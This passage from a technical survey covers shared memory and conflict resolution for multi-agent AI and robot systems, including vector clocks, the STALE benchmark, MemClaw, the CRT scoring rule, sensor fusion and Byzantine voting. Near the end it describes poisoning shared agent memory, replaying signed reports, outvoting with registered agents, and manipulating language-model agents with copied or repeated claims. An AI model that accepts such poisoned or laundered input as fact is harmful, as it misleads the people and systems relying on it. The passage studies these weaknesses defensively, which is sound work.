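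Amazon used this method in Dynamo, an internal storage system that predates DynamoDB. According to All Things Distributed's *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007), the system dropped superseded versions automatically. When it found concurrent versions, it returned all of them and left the application to merge them.

Vector clocks order writes, not the observations behind them. Two concurrent entries about an aisle can both be right if the aisle changed between the observations. A robot can also read the latest entry and then replace it with something it saw earlier, so each record needs an observation time as well as a vector.

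Vector clocks also miss any influence that passes outside the system. In Baquero's example, one partner in a couple reserves dinner and phones the other, who then books the cinema. The reservation system cannot connect the two bookings.

Vectors get long with many writers, which could be a problem for systems that start a new agent for each task. Keeping one number per server makes them shorter but can lose data. *Dotted Version Vectors* (2010) describes a case in which two clients write independently through the same server, the later write appears to supersede the earlier one, and the server discards a valid change. The remedy is to store the newest write separately from the writes its client had already seen.

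### Contradictions that no key comparison reveals

When a store files two records under the same key, such as "aisle 7 status", a program can easily compare their values. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests conflicts that this comparison misses. In its main example, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message does not explicitly contradict the first, and a store might file one under "commute" and the other under "health". But an assistant that now recommends a cycling route is relying on an outdated fact.

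This is called an implicit conflict. In the easier type, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user whose home was in Seattle may later talk about getting electricity and water connected at a new place in Portland. In the harder type, a change in one attribute invalidates a belief about another, as with the broken leg.

The benchmark has 400 scenarios, which a language model wrote and experts reviewed. Each scenario is embedded in up to 150,000 tokens of mostly unrelated conversation and comes with three questions. One asks whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes the old belief is still true, for example by asking for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The last mentions neither the old belief nor the new fact but depends on the new fact, such as a request for this week's commute plan.

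The table gives the percentage of correct answers for easier conflicts before the slash and for harder ones after it. CUPMem is a memory system that Chao and colleagues built themselves.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | New task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
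| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21.0 | 10.0 / 9.0 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| CUPMem with GPT-4o mini | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the models without a memory system, at 55.2%. It usually recognized an outdated belief when asked about it, but often accepted the same belief when a question assumed it was true. This is worrying for teams of agents because ordinary instructions contain many assumptions. For example, "Collect the order through aisle 7" assumes that aisle 7 is clear.

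A perfect score may not be realistic. One example treats a scorpion in the user's boot as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on vacation. Grading errors probably explain little of the gap between the actual scores and a perfect one, because the language model that graded the answers agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time.

The Claude score comes from a later table on the project's code page, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*. The table includes no model released after the spring of 2026, and other tests of newer models give mixed results. Letta's *Evaluating memory in production agents*, from a company that sells agent memory, reports that Claude Opus 5 removed outdated entries without being told to, while GPT-5.6 Luna left three old corrections in place and added a fourth below them. *MEME*, a benchmark of facts that depend on each other, found that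 six memory systems carried a change through to dependent facts only 2.9% of the time on average. Most stronger models did not close this gap. The one exception was an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and kept its memory in files. Newer models would probably score higher on STALE, but these results don't show by how much.

### Why finding the new evidence is not enough

Better search would not fix most of these failures. In LightMem, the best existing memory system Chao and colleagues tested, search found the new evidence in 77.5% of cases across the direct questions and those with a false assumption. Even when it had that evidence, LightMem failed on 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of those with a false assumption.

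When the new information arrived, LightMem's search retrieved the old entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing a change. Both entries therefore usually stayed in memory as if current. A later question about cycling resembles the old entry about cycling much more than the new one about the leg, so for direct questions the old entry ranked first in 88.2% of cases and the new one in only 5.2%.

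Chao and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in two Qwen models. They found only weak attention between the new conversation and the old one, so the models apparently did little to reconcile the two before they processed the question. Correct answers tended to go with more attention to the new conversation, but the extra attention may not be what made them correct.

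In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They gave two models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. When the statements were the newest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in every new error the model gave the outdated answer.

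Many of the outdated statements matched common knowledge, while the newer ones were invented. One newer statement was that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is by Beaumarchais. The models may therefore have given the outdated answers because they were familiar rather than because they were old. A real change, such as a new delivery address, would not contradict common knowledge, so the effect could be smaller in practice.

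CUPMem tries to resolve conflicts when new information arrives. A language model looks for old entries that it might affect, including those under other keys, and marks each one as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. Later answers can rely only on current entries. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But on new tasks, CUPMem scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an up-to-date memory doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The same team designed the benchmark and CUPMem, so an independent test would be more convincing.

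### Rules for choosing between records

The simplest rule is to keep the latest write. It works well when later statements are always corrections. This is mostly true in MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that treats the newest statement about a fact as the right one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, applied the rule with a simple program and no language model, and it answered 80.25% of the conflict questions. The rule fails when the later statement is false. In one case, "The capital of India is Grosseto" replaced the correct statement about New Delhi, although New Delhi was still the expected answer. The rule also failed in the AWS outage, where an old plan replaced a newer one because a slow program wrote it last.

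Giving each record one authoritative writer, like the owners in PlanFence, prevents competing writes. But the other agents then depend on the information that writer has. If only the map server may change an aisle's status, a robot that has lost its connection can't report a pallet blocking the aisle, and the other robots will keep planning routes through it.

A system can also rank its sources and accept the higher-ranked one. The Tupolev crew at Überlingen effectively did this when it followed the controller instead of TCAS. The opposite ranking would probably have prevented that collision, but any fixed ranking fails when the higher-ranked source is wrong.

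Mergeable data types, usually called conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), combine versions instead of choosing between them. Each type has a merge rule that gives the same result whatever order the versions arrive in, even if some arrive twice. Merging two copies of a growing set of reports, for example, keeps every report in either. *Complete CALM* (2026) describes this more formally as updates that only move upward in a join-semilattice, an ordering where any two versions have a smallest version that includes both.

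Merging concurrent versions of a record can bring back deleted items. Dynamo's shopping carts merged versions so that customers never lost an item they had added, but items they had deleted could reappear. This is only a nuisance in a cart, but in a list of permissions it could restore access that an administrator had just revoked. Designers can store removals as well, but they then need a rule for when the same item is added and removed simultaneously. Keeping the item works for a cart, but a list of permissions needs to apply the removal.

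Finally, a system can keep both records and mark them as disputed. *StateFuse* (2026) tested this on 282 conflict questions from MemoryAgentBench. When the system had to answer, its accuracy was 97.5%, the same as under a latest-write-wins rule. When it could decline to answer disputed questions, accuracy fell to 64.9%, but it flagged every contradiction and was falsely certain in only 2.1% of cases. Other stores that listed the conflicting values did equally well, so the benefit came from showing the conflict and allowing the system to abstain. The benchmark understates how useful abstaining would be in practice, because the expected answer is nearly always the newest statement.

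Marking records as disputed causes problems when a robot has to act before the dispute is resolved. For example, a robot that waits at an aisle with conflicting records may block the robots behind it. When the dispute is about a physical fact, the best response is probably to have a robot check it again, if one is close enough.

### Agreement, truth and the CALM theorem

Designers of replicated data often aim for strong eventual consistency, which means that copies with the same updates have the same content. Li and Lee (2025), in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, define this mathematically and prove when a system achieves it. The guarantee is useful, but it ensures only that the copies match, not that they are accurate. If a robot mistakes a shadow for a pallet and its report spreads, every copy will record the aisle as blocked. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026) note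 in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that protocols that settle the order of writes also don't determine which claim is true.

Agents often have to coordinate to reach agreement, which means waiting for messages from each other before they continue. According to the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program can reach consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that new information never makes it withdraw an earlier conclusion (Hellerstein and Alvaro, *Keeping CALM*, 2019).

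The question "Has any robot reported a blockage in aisle 7 today?" is monotonic because no later report can change a yes, so a robot can act on a yes immediately. But before entering an aisle, a robot usually needs to confirm that no blockage has been reported. That answer is not monotonic, because a report may still be in transit, and confirming that every report has arrived takes coordination.

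In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, Meiklejohn (2026) discusses a travel-planning experiment in which language-model agents shared a notebook that they could add to but not edit. With the notebook and an agent that directed the conversation, 25% of plans met all the requirements, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook needed little coordination because agents could not withdraw entries, and that editing would have required locks or version vectors.

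This is right for the notebook's contents, which will eventually be the same for everyone. But looking up the latest hotel price is a non-monotonic query, since a newer price may arrive after the agent has read the notebook. Agents using an append-only notebook therefore still need to check a fact before a protected action.

CALM also gives designers limited guidance. *Complete CALM* points out that earlier results show only that a non-monotonic program needs coordination somewhere, not where the coordination belongs or what it should accomplish.

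### Governed shared memory

Caura.ai sells MemClaw, a shared memory service for teams of agents. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and reports tests on the live service. The same group built the service and the test software, and did not compare MemClaw with any other system.

Each memory in MemClaw records who wrote it, who may read it, whether it is current, and which older memory it replaces. The writer can also state the fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as "billing service, region, Frankfurt". If a new memory gives a different value for the same subject and property, and that property can have only one value at a time, MemClaw marks the older memory as outdated and links the new one to it.

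To test this, the researchers wrote pairs of contradictory facts, some one after the other and some simultaneously. In 90 of 200 trials, MemClaw accepted both facts, and each time it marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. However, it detected a contradiction in only 98 of the 200 trials. Most of the other trials failed because a duplicate filter rejected one or both facts before the contradiction check ran.

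The filter compares wording, so it could reject "the service runs in Dublin" as a duplicate of "the service runs in Frankfurt" and leave the outdated region in place. The rejections also included exact duplicates that the test software had produced by accident, so the share rejected in real use may be lower. The researchers suggest running the contradiction check first when a writer has supplied the three parts.

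The 90 successes show that MemClaw reliably applies its rule of preferring the newer memory, but not that the newer memory was true. The service also preserved provenance well. The researchers could trace all 50 chains of four linked memories back to their start and identify each writer correctly.

They also found a security flaw that let an agent read a memory if it knew the memory's identifier, even when the memory belonged to another team's agents and the permission rules should have blocked access. The company fixed the flaw during the study, and none of 36 later attempts succeeded.

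### The Conflict Resolution Tracer

Jlassi and colleagues propose a different rule in their Conflict Resolution Tracer (CRT). This software sits between agents and their shared memory and uses no language model. It handles each new claim in four steps:

1. It rejects claims in the wrong format and rates the evidence for the rest.
2. It freezes a record whose value keeps switching back and forth. Otherwise, it locks the record so that only one agent can write to it.
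3. It scores the new claim and the stored one.
4. It saves the claim with the higher score and archives the other. If the scores differ by less than 0.05, it keeps the stored claim active and saves the new one as a pending alternative.

By default, the score is a simple average:

score = (recency + evidence + trust) / 3

The recency score starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours. The evidence score depends mainly on the type of evidence, with 0.85 for a tool's output and 0.30 for an agent's unsupported claim. The trust score is the share of the agent's past claims in that subject area that outside checks confirmed, and it starts at 0.5. CRT ignores an agent's stated confidence, so an agent cannot win a conflict by overstating it.

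Suppose a scanner reported that a shelf holds 40 boxes, and an agent now claims without evidence that the shelf is empty. The agent's claim scores (1 + 0.30 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.60. A 12-hour-old scan scores 0.69, so CRT still accepts the scan. At 24 hours the scan scores 0.62, which is too close to 0.60 to choose between them, so CRT keeps both. At 48 hours the scan scores 0.53, and CRT accepts the agent's claim instead.

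This treats the two claims as rival answers to the same question, although both may be right. If somebody emptied the shelf a minute ago, a correct report of the change would lose to the old scan. Even a second scan would win outright only if the first were more than about five and a half hours old. Designers can shorten the half-life, and for something like aisle traffic it would have to be seconds.

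The researchers ran their own comparison with latest-write-wins on three datasets: Twitter rumors, web-sourced answers to questions, and artificial agent memories. A wrong overwrite is a decision in which the correct value was available but the rule chose another.

| Dataset | Rule | Cases decided | Correct, of those decided | Correct, of all cases | Wrong overwrites, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
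| Rumors | CRT | 73.7% | 17.7% | 13.0% | – |
| | Latest write | 100% | 16.0% | 16.0% | – |
| Web answers | CRT | 20.6% | 42.2% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| | Latest write | 89.5% | 38.4% | 34.3% | 12.2% |
| Agent memories | CRT | 57.7% | 69.2% | 39.9% | 12.7% |
| | Latest write | 96.6% | 58.8% | 56.8% | 23.3% |

CRT made significantly fewer wrong overwrites, in the statistical sense, on both datasets where these could be measured. Its gain in accuracy on the cases it decided was significant only for the artificial memories. However, it left many cases undecided, especially for the web answers, where the share was almost four fifths. That may be acceptable for medical records, where a wrong entry can do more harm than a delay, but not for a robot that needs a route immediately.

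Most of CRT's errors on web answers occurred when all the stored claims were false, so no rule for choosing between them could have helped. CRT was wrong in 58% of the cases it decided, but in only 3.9% did it choose a false claim over a correct one.

CRT also gives reproducible results only if claims arrive one at a time. Replaying the same claims in sequence always left the memory in the same state. When agents submitted them simultaneously, the memory ended up in the same state in 30% of runs for one workload and in none for the other two. CRT lost no claims, but timing determined which claim became active.

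## Combining uncertain reports from several agents

A rule that picks one of two conflicting records discards the information in the other. If the records are measurements, agents can often combine them into an estimate more accurate than either, but only if they know how the errors are related.

### Weighting reports by their variance

Suppose two robots measure how far along aisle 7 a pallet is lying. One reports 10 meters and the other 14, each with a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared error, so each robot is typically off by about 2 meters. A weighted average of two reports, wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, has the variance

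w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂ + 2w(1 − w)c

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two reports. The covariance c is positive if the errors tend to go in the same direction and 0 if they are independent. With independent errors, the best weights are proportional to 1/v₁ and 1/v₂, and the variance v of the result follows from

1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂

For the two robots, 1/v = 1/4 + 1/4, so the fused estimate is 12 meters with a variance of 2. If the second robot had a better sensor with a variance of 1, its report would get four times the weight of the first robot's. The estimate would then be 13.2 meters with a variance of 0.8.

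### Counting one measurement twice

Now suppose the second robot never saw the pallet and only relayed the first robot's report of 10 meters. The two errors are identical, so c is 4, and the variance of the average is 4 for any weights. A robot that assumes the errors are independent still calculates a variance of 2.

Every further relay makes this worse. With five copies of the report, the calculated variance is 4/5 = 0.8. If two robots hold the same estimate and keep exchanging and fusing it, the calculated variance halves each time. After ten exchanges it is about 0.004, or a typical error of 6 centimeters. The real error is still about 2 meters, so a robot that leaves a 20-centimeter safety margin could hit the pallet.

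Relaying is only one cause. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) also lists shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations and common models of how objects move. To reduce the problem, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends that, where possible, robots send each other what a new measurement added to their estimate instead of the whole estimate.

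Reports with a common source are not always worthless repeats. Several agents may read the same blurry image, and each may make its own reading errors. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a formula for this case. If the source's error has variance s and each agent adds an independent error with variance r, the average of m reports has variance

s + r/m

Suppose several agents' reports share an error with variance s = 3, and each report also has its own independent error with variance r = 1. A single report then has an error variance of 4, and the average of two has a variance of 3.5. Averaging more reports cannot bring the variance below 3, because every report contains the shared error.

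Bara tested this with a small language model that estimated a fictional company's revenue from a short memo. With one report per memo, 95% intervals contained the true revenue in 94.0% of cases. When Bara pooled 32 reports on the same memo as if they were independent, this coverage fell to 26.3%. Accounting for the shared memo kept coverage between 85% and 94%. With 16 reports on 16 different memos, treating the reports as independent worked as well as the corrected method, so the number of reports alone did not cause the drop. The model also tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo, so rereading helped less than the formula predicts.

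### Covariance intersection

Robots often don't know the covariance of their reports. Covariance intersection gives a variance that is safe whatever the covariance is. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) credits the method to Julier and Uhlmann. It uses a weight ω between 0 and 1:

1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

x = v[ωx₁/v₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/v₂]

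To see why this is safe, let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of the two reports. The error of x is then a weighted average of ve₁/v₁ and ve₂/v₂, with weights ω and 1 − ω. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so

(error of x)² ≤ ωv²e₁²/v₁² + (1 − ω)v²e₂²/v₂²

On average, e₁² equals v₁ and e₂² equals v₂. The average squared error of x is therefore at most v²[ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂], which equals v. This bound holds however e₁ and e₂ are related.

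If two reports each have variance 4, then 1/v = ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4 = 1/4, so the combined variance v is 4 for any ω. This is correct if one report is a copy of the other.

If the reports are independent, the method wastes information. With equal weights, it gives the average of 12 meters for reports of 10 and 14, but a variance of 4 when the true variance is 2. With ten independent reports, it would still give 4 instead of 0.4. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method treats all reports as completely correlated and cannot benefit from any independence. A robot may then slow down or take another measurement unnecessarily. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, attributes this gap to not knowing the correlation, and argues that it can be worth measuring.

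The method is more useful when robots have different information. Suppose one robot's estimate of a pallet's position has a variance of 1 along the aisle and 9 across it, and another robot's estimate has a variance of 9 along the aisle and 1 across it. With ω = 1/2, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, whereas assuming independence would give 0.9. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion with completely unknown correlation as mature, and fusion with partial knowledge of the correlation as an active research area. Provenance can supply some of that knowledge. If each report lists the measurements it came from, a robot can drop the repeats and fuse the remaining reports as independent, provided nothing else links their errors.

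The safety guarantee holds only if the variances that go into the formula are correct. If a robot reports a variance of 0.004 because it has counted the same measurement many times, covariance intersection will mostly adopt that robot's estimate. An old report also needs a larger variance than it had originally, because the object may have moved since then.

### Testing whether two reports contradict each other

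Both ways of fusing ignore how far apart the reports are. If the robots reported 10 and 18 meters, inverse-variance fusion would place the pallet at 14 meters with a variance of 2, although neither robot saw it there. Before fusing, a robot should therefore compare the squared difference with the summed variances:

score = (x₁ − x₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the score exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of cases where both robots measured the same thing correctly. With a variance of 4 for each report:

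| Reports | Squared difference | Summed variances | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 14 | 16 | 8 | 2 | Pass |
| 10 and 18 | 64 | 8 | 8 | Fail |

The denominator v₁ + v₂ is correct only if the errors are independent. In general, the difference has variance v₁ + v₂ − 2c, where c is the covariance of the errors. If both robots rely on the same badly calibrated map, c might be 3, which would reduce the variance of the difference from 8 to 2. Reports of 10 and 14 would then score 16/2 = 8 and fail, although they pass the standard test with a score of 16/8 = 2. Exact copies always score 0 on the standard test, so a pass is not evidence that two robots have confirmed each other.

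The test also misses contradictions when the reports are very uncertain. If each report has a variance of 25, values of 10 and 18 score only 1.28. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses a similar test to compare a robot's measurement with the predicted value. The method stops declaring new faults while the estimate is too uncertain, and it counts a robot as healthy again only after several normal readings in a row.

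Even when every robot in a large team reports honestly, some comparisons between reports will fail by chance. Twenty robots make 190 pairs, so a 5% error rate produces about ten false alarms. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* therefore recommends watching the scores over time, since persistent deviations suggest an overlooked correlation or a timing error. A robot can't tell from a single failure which report is wrong, or whether the pallet moved between the two measurements.

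### Merging robots' maps

Robots that start in different places build maps in different coordinate systems. To merge two maps, software looks for places that appear in both. Each match suggests how to shift and rotate one map onto the other. False matches are a serious risk in a warehouse, where many aisles look alike. *Geometric Multi-Session Map Merging with Learned Local Descriptors* (2025) states that a single misalignment can spoil the merged map.

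That system uses pairwise consistency maximization, which checks whether each pair of matches implies compatible alignments, then looks for the largest group of matches that are all compatible with each other. Suppose four matches imply that the second map should move by 10.0, 10.2, 9.9 and 17.0 meters. With a tolerance of half a meter, the software keeps the first three and rejects the last. Finding the largest group can take a very long time when there are many matches, so the software uses approximate methods.

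*An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes a multi-robot system that can also check matches against odometry, each robot's record of its own movements. Strict checks may reject correct matches too. In *LEMON-Mapping* (2025), the software first aligns the maps using the accepted matches, then restores any rejected match whose two positions are now less than 2 meters apart.

The largest group of consistent matches can be wrong. If a robot confuses aisle 7 with aisle 8, all the racks in the aisle may match perfectly and imply the same wrong shift. These matches all stem from one mistake, so having many of them doesn't make the shift more likely to be correct.

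Robots also can't count on receiving each other's maps promptly. *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) reports delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds, not counting computation, in a field test on terrain resembling another planet. Robots tended to lose contact at distances of about 40 meters or more. Each robot therefore kept its own map for immediate use and periodically corrected it with the team's results.

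### Delayed messages between vehicles

Cars can share what their sensors detect, so that one car learns about vehicles hidden from its own view. If a message is 100 milliseconds old, a vehicle traveling at 15 meters per second has since moved 1.5 meters. *EgoRefine* (Kong, Zang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for combining such messages on V2V4Real, a set of recordings from two connected cars.

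The table gives each system's average precision as a percentage. This score falls when a system misses vehicles or detects ones that aren't there. A detection counted only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered.

| Method | No delay | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car alone | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
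| AttFuse | 33.3 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 25.1 |
| CoBEVT | 38.8 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| TraF-Align | 44.1 | 40.0 | 39.5 | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| EgoRefine | 47.5 | 43.2 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 41.8 |

Without delay, every method beat the lone car. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, four of the eight older methods did worse than the lone car, and at 300 milliseconds all eight did. TraF-Align and EgoRefine, which predict how objects have moved since the message was sent, still did much better than the lone car. EgoRefine also uses the receiving car's current view to guide this prediction, and gives delayed data less weight where it doesn't match that view.

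The delay mostly made vehicle positions less precise. When a 50% overlap was enough to count as a detection, all methods still beat the lone car at a delay of 400 milliseconds. They also beat it at the strict threshold on a second dataset, in which cars received data from roadside sensors. Old messages can therefore still help a car notice a hidden vehicle, even if they no longer help to locate it precisely.

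Other designs limit the influence of old data more directly. Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026), in *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*, adjust a delayed message for the sender's known movement and then allow only limited further corrections. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026) gives stale data less weight. The method's precision at the strict threshold fell only from 37.3% to 35.3% when the radio channel became congested.

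It is less certain whether such errors cause accidents. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that delays raised the collision rate of one system, V2XViT, from 26.3% to 42.1% in simulated drives. The rate for a car without shared data was 36.8%, and the other three systems did no worse than that. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/19, so there were probably 19 routes, and V2XViT with delays had one more collision than the car without shared data.

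### Faulty and malicious reporters

Variances describe honest errors, but a broken or malicious agent may report anything, with any variance. One attack is to resend a genuine old report, such as one that aisle 7 is clear. A digital signature doesn't prevent this, because the original sender did sign the report. The signed part needs to include the observation time and a serial number, so that receivers can reject reports that are too old or that they have already seen. Both checks are necessary, since an attacker can also hold back a report and deliver it late, when the receiver hasn't seen it before.

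Someone can poison a shared memory by planting a false entry that agents later read as fact. Those agents may then write further entries based on it, which make it look well supported. CRT, the memory software of Jlassi and colleagues, rejects replayed signatures and scores unsigned evidence at only 0.10 out of 1. It also gradually returns an agent's trust score to neutral if nobody has checked the agent's claims for a while. But a signature proves only who sent a report, so a hijacked sensor with a valid key would still get the high score that CRT gives tool output.

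If several agents report on the same thing, the group can use a rule that tolerates some false reports. The guarantees depend on f, the largest number of faulty agents the designers expect:

| Rule | Agents needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2f + 1 | The result is right if all honest agents are right |
| Trimmed average | 2f + 1 | The result lies within the range of the honest reports |
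| Byzantine agreement | 3f + 1 | All honest agents accept the same value |

Honest agents also make mistakes, which weakens majority votes. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 30% of the time. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) calculates that the majority is wrong 16.3% of the time if the errors are independent. If one of the five always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is wrong 34.8% of the time, which is more often than a single honest agent.

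A trimmed average discards the f highest and f lowest reports and averages the rest. With reports of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 1,000 meters, the ordinary average is 208.4, while discarding one report at each end gives 11. If at most f reports are false, any false value above all the honest ones is discarded, because keeping it would require f more false values above it. But a lying agent can still push the result toward one end of the honest range.

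A Byzantine agent may tell different agents different things. Suppose A tells B that the aisle is clear but tells C that it is blocked. C then tells B that A said "blocked". B can't tell whether A or C is lying, so three agents are too few to tolerate one liar. Four agents can compare enough messages to agree. Fewer agents can be enough if messages are signed and arrive within a known time. The agents can still agree on a false value.

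All three rules rely on the assumption that no more than f agents fail together, which may not hold if the agents run on the same model or read the same poisoned entry. An attacker who can register any number of agents can outvote the honest ones, so a system has to control who may join.

### Repeated claims and language models

Language models face the same problem when they read several texts that support a claim. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of research agents, distinguishes testimony from hearsay. Testimony comes from a source that established the fact directly, while hearsay has passed through at least one intermediary that did not. "The supplier told me" could be either, so an agent needs to know where the supplier got the information.

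In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of them when one news outlet reported them and 71% when three outlets carried the identical text. For phi4, another small model, the figure rose from 21% to 90%. A note that all the reports were reprints of one story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims without the note and none with it. The models had no other way to check the claims, and they accepted true ones at nearly the same rates, so the test measures how they count sources rather than how well they recognize lies.

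Some newer models weigh related reports almost perfectly when told how the reports are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models three reports from each of two sources and told them exactly how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. In one setting, three agreeing reports provided as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both weighted them at 1.70. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three exact copies as about 2.9 independent reports instead of one.

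An instruction to count each source once made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies, but it made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent. Like covariance intersection, the instruction prevents double counting but wastes independent evidence.

In practice, agents rarely receive such exact information, and they can't always work it out from the reports' text. Bara proves this with two reports that agree, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If one is a copy of the other, the claim has a 70% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance is 84.5%. The reports look the same in both cases, so no rule based only on their content can give the right answer in both.

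Discussion among agents can make this worse. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that repeated debate reduced the effective number of independent voters and led to more unanimous wrong answers. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted rumors more than half the time under majority voting. A judge with access to the original material also accepted them at least half the time.

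Removing copied reports before a model reads them helps if software can recognize the copies. In a test by Metales and colleagues with claims inserted into real news articles, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of copied lies. When it saw only one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9%. Comparing wording caught none of the copies that a language model had rewritten. Comparing the names in the articles caught most of these, but only 17% of real articles that journalists had based on a common source. Logging the source of each claim when an agent writes it down is more reliable, as PlanFence does with the inputs of a plan.

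## Representing what an agent does not know

Logging the source of a claim helps agents avoid counting the claim twice, but it doesn't show how uncertain the claim is. A planner can allow for that uncertainty only if the record includes it.

### Six ways to record doubt

| Form | Example | What a planner can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with a timestamp | "Clear at 9:00:00" | Reject old entries, or estimate the chance of a change | Age means little without a rate of change |
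| Probability | "Blocked: 0.12" | Weigh the risk of driving in against the cost of a detour | Somebody has to supply a trustworthy number |
| Range or set | "The pallet is in aisle 7 or 8" | Choose an action that is safe in every listed case | It doesn't indicate which case is likelier |
| Verbal label | "Probably clear" | Rely on some facts more than others | Readers attach different numbers to the same word |
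| Disagreement among predictors | Two predictors expect a blockage and two don't | Notice situations the predictors have not learned | All of them can be wrong together |
| "Unknown" | "No robot has looked" | Send a robot to look, or drive slowly | It gives no help in estimating the risk |

A probability is the most useful form for weighing risks, but it goes stale like any other entry. If a robot stores "blocked: 0.01" and drives off, the number may be far too low a minute later. It is therefore better to store the observation with its time and calculate the probability when an agent needs it.

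A range or set suits cases where a mistake would be unacceptable. If a robot knows only that a pallet is in aisle 7 or 8, it can take aisle 9 without finding out which. Sets go out of date too, but a planner can correct for this by enlarging them. If a forklift drives at up to 2 meters per second, its possible positions extend 2 meters further in each direction every second.

Language-model agents can also keep a set of plausible actions. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) mentions agents that ask for help when this set contains more than one action. These agents use conformal prediction, which takes past cases with known answers, finds a cutoff at which the set contained the right answer in, say, 90% of them, and applies that cutoff to new cases. The 90% rate holds only if the new cases resemble the old ones.

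An agent needs a separate entry for "unknown" because a planner may treat a blank as free space, and a probability of 0.5 implies that about half of unseen aisles are blocked. If the fleet's past observations show that one aisle in six is usually blocked, 1/6 is a reasonable starting estimate for an aisle nobody has seen. Without such observations, there is no basis for choosing a number.

### Chance and ignorance

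As far as the fleet can tell, it is a matter of chance whether a vehicle will enter aisle 7 in the next second, so a planner should leave a safety margin. But a vehicle either is or isn't in the aisle now, and the planner can reduce its ignorance about that by having a robot look.

Agents can be ignorant of the current state or of how the world changes. Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, separate the second kind of ignorance from chance with an equation for the next state:

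next state = f(x, u, θ) + ε

Here x is the current state, u is the agent's action, θ stands for the parameters that govern how the world changes, and ε is random noise. An agent can learn θ from experience, but ε is different every time. The parameters may also drift, as traffic rates do when a shift changes.

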